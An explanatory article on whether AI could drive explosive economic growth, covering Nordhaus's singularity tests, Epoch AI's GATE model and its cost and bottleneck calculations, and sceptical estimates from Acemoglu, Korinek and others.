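In *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (2017; journal version 2021), William Nordhaus, who compiled the long record of computing costs, asked whether this process could make growth explode. He defines a singularity as economic growth above 20% a year. If σ is above 1, information capital takes a growing share of income, and the economy can invest its extra output in more of that capital, which speeds up growth again. In a simulation with constant labour, a σ of 1.25 and technology that makes capital 10% more productive each year, growth explodes after about 70 years. Wages also rise very fast, even as labour's share of income shrinks towards zero.

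Nordhaus also looked at consumer spending. If people spent a growing share of their income on the products whose prices fall fastest, overall growth would speed up, up to a limit. US data on 89 categories of spending since 1929 show that spending has instead shifted slightly away from these products, which has slowed growth by about 0.1 percentage points a year.

Nordhaus then applied six tests to production:

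| Sign of an approaching singularity | Finding for the United States | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Capital substitutes easily for labour (σ above 1) | σ is close to 1 | Ambiguous |
| Productivity growth is speeding up | It peaked in the 1950s and was about 1% a year from 2000 to 2014 | Negative |
| Capital's share of income is rising | Up almost 0.5 points a year since 2000 | Positive |
| Capital is growing faster and faster relative to output | The ratio has fallen slowly since 1960 | Negative |
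| Information capital is a rising share of all capital | Rising, mainly because of software and other intellectual property | Positive |
| Hidden gains from computers appear as faster productivity growth in other industries | No broad acceleration | Negative |

In the simulation, growth passes 20% when capital earns about 80% of income. If the trend since 2000 continued, capital's share would reach that level around 2100. Information capital would take more than a century to reach 80% of the capital stock, and Nordhaus concluded that the singularity is not near.

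The share equation also suggests that cheaper hardware alone would not raise computing from 1% of income to 80%. With σ at 1.25, that rise requires the price of computing to fall by a factor of about 25 billion relative to wages. GATE caps hardware efficiency gains at 100,000-fold, which would raise the share to only about 15%. The rest of the increase would have to come from better software, higher wages or a higher σ.

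These tests are least able to rule out a higher elasticity, because their data end by 2015 and describe computers that mostly helped people work. If AI learns to do whole jobs, σ could rise well above its past value. Nordhaus draws a similar distinction between steam and electricity, which multiplied human effort, and superintelligent machines, which would replace human intelligence.

Newer productivity data are mixed. According to Axios, the economist Ernie Tedeschi found that US output per hour has risen but total factor productivity (TFP) has barely changed. Businesses are using existing factories, hotels and GPU clusters more intensively. Productivity is growing faster in industries that use a lot of AI, but that was already true before the pandemic, when language models were much weaker.

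### How GATE turns computation into output

GATE models substitution one task at a time. It converts computation into output in three steps:

1. **Training determines which tasks AI can do.** At the start, AI does about 10% of tasks. By default, the share begins to rise when training reaches about 10^30.6 effective FLOP and hits 100% at 10^36.5. In between, each tenfold increase in training automates another 15% of tasks or so. Running a model for longer can replace up to 2.5 of those tenfold increases.
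2. **The remaining computation runs AI workers.** The number of AI workers on a task is the computation assigned to it divided by the amount needed to match one person. That amount rises from 10^15 FLOP a year for the easiest task to 10^24 for the hardest.
3. **AI and human workers produce output together with capital.** Output is proportional to labour^0.65 × capital^0.35. Tasks complement each other, so a shortage of work on one holds back the whole economy.

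The computing requirement for the easiest task comes from an early neural network for recognising handwritten digits. For the hardest task, Epoch AI started with an estimate that the brain does about 3 × 10^22 FLOP a year, then raised it because brains are very efficient. The 10^28 FLOP a year available at the start could run about 300 million AI workers on a task halfway along the scale, but only 10,000 on the hardest one, if AI could do those tasks.

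### The cost of an AI worker

GATE's starting hardware efficiency is 10^18 FLOP per year per dollar. An AI worker on the hardest task therefore needs $1 million of chips. The time until the same worker needs only $50,000 of chips, a 20-fold fall, is ln 20 divided by the log rate of improvement:

| Source of improvement | Log rate 0.275 | Log rate 0.40 | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hardware only | 10.9 years | 7.5 years | 3.4 years |
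| Hardware only, slowing towards GATE's ceiling | 12.6 | 8.7 | 3.9 |
| Hardware, plus software that doubles in efficiency every 16 months | 3.8 | 3.3 | 0.5 |

The hardware rate matters a great deal if software stands still, and very little if software improves at GATE's default starting pace. (The last row ignores both the hardware and software ceilings.)

A salary is a yearly cost, so a $50,000 salary should be compared with the yearly cost of owning chips, not their purchase price. Oliner and Sichel's formula gives that yearly cost. At the slower rate, chips lose 27.5% of their value each year as better ones arrive. Adding a 4% return and GATE's 30% depreciation, the first $1 million of chips costs $615,000 a year. At the faster rate it costs $740,000, because the chips lose value sooner. If software doesn't improve, the yearly cost falls to $50,000 after 9.1 years at the slower rate and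 6.7 years at the faster one, before counting electricity and buildings.

Uncertainty about the task itself is much larger. Epoch AI says the 10^24 figure could be off by a factor of 100 in either direction, so the first AI worker might need anywhere from $10,000 to $100 million of chips. At a log rate of 0.275, hardware takes about 17 years to improve by a factor of 100.

Most businesses also pay by the token instead of buying chips. The Federal Reserve (2026) notes that token prices include memory costs and the provider's markup, and that a more capable model may cost more per token but need fewer tokens for a task. How quickly AI can compete with labour on cost therefore depends partly on whether growing chip supply eases the upward pressure on token prices.

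### GATE's growth results

*GATE* predicts that economic growth during the period of automation will be between 2 and 20 times the recent average of about 3% a year. In *AI and explosive growth redux*, Potlogea and Ho (2025) report that growth can pass 20% a year once AI has automated 30% of tasks. Growth passes 30% a year, their threshold for explosive growth, when AI has automated about 50% to 70% of tasks.

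Epoch AI describes GATE's outputs as conditional on its assumptions and recommends using them to study broad patterns rather than to make precise predictions. The model's default settings produce 23% growth in 2027, which Potlogea and Ho call extremely unlikely. Its recommended AI investment for 2025 is $25 trillion, more than 100 times Epoch AI's $200 billion figure for actual compute spending in 2024. One questionable assumption is that software alone can replace people at every task, including physical work that would need robots.

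According to Epoch AI, the parameters that matter most are the training needed for full automation, how far below that level automation begins, and the returns to hardware and software R&D. Its list does not include the starting rate of hardware improvement.

A rough comparison supports leaving it off. With constant research spending, raising the rate from 0.275 to 0.40 makes hardware about 2.5 times as efficient after ten years as it would otherwise be, a difference of 0.4 orders of magnitude. If developers put all the extra computation into training, AI could automate about an additional 6% of all tasks while automation is rising. By comparison, the plausible range for the training requirement, from 10^33 to 10^41 FLOP, spans eight orders of magnitude.

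### The case for low growth

According to Potlogea and Ho, the economist Daron Acemoglu expects a far smaller effect, estimating that AI will add less than 2% in total to US output over ten years. That is plausible if AI helps with only a small part of the economy. For example, cutting costs by 30% on tasks that make up 5% of output would raise output by about 1.5%. Even if computation were free, the savings could not exceed that 5%, so how fast hardware becomes more efficient would hardly matter.

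Bottlenecks could keep the effect on growth small even if AI does many tasks. Bontadini and colleagues cite work on "weak links", in which output depends on the tasks that are hardest to improve. Cheaper AI then adds little to output if it mostly speeds up other tasks.

GATE's production equation can show how much this matters. Suppose AI supplies unlimited labour for some tasks and none for the others, while capital stays fixed. Compared with an economy where people do everything, output rises by these factors:

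| Tasks AI does | Default bottlenecks, displaced workers move to other tasks | Default bottlenecks, nobody moves | Strongest bottlenecks in GATE's range, nobody moves |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 1.8× | 1.4× | 1.05× |
| 50% | 3.1× | 2× | 1.09× |
| 90% | 45× | 10× | 1.35× |

If AI took over half of all tasks in ten years, the middle row would mean average growth of 12%, 7% or 0.9% a year. The last figure adds up to about 9% over the decade, which is more than four times Acemoglu's upper limit but a small gain for so much automation. Cheaper chips would not change these numbers, because the AI labour is already unlimited.

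Potlogea and Ho reply that even much stricter bottlenecks usually don't prevent a large acceleration in GATE. They also ran the model with three obstacles at once: developers who capture only part of the benefit of their research, investors who doubt that full automation is possible, and displaced workers who cannot change tasks. Growth still reached 12% a year when AI had automated 40% of tasks, and became explosive around full automation. But by default, AI in GATE eventually automates every task, which removes the last bottleneck. If some essential tasks can never be automated, the fixed rows of the table are a better guide.

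Korinek and McKelvey make a different argument against relying on past experience. Better semiconductors and free internet services had a limited effect on the economy because people needed time and attention to use them. AI could remove that limit by replacing human labour.

So far, most of the evidence fits the sceptics' view better. Korinek and McKelvey calculate that AI's quality gains would have added 2 percentage points to US growth in 2024 and 4 in 2025 if they had passed fully into final output, but measured growth stayed moderate. Bontadini and colleagues' estimates also fit an economy held back by weak links and too little investment in reorganising work around AI. That could change as firms adapt, and Potlogea and Ho argue against high confidence in either direction. GATE omits robots and the slow spread of new technology, which could make its projected growth too fast, but it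 also omits productivity gains outside AI and the possibility that AI rapidly improves its own software.
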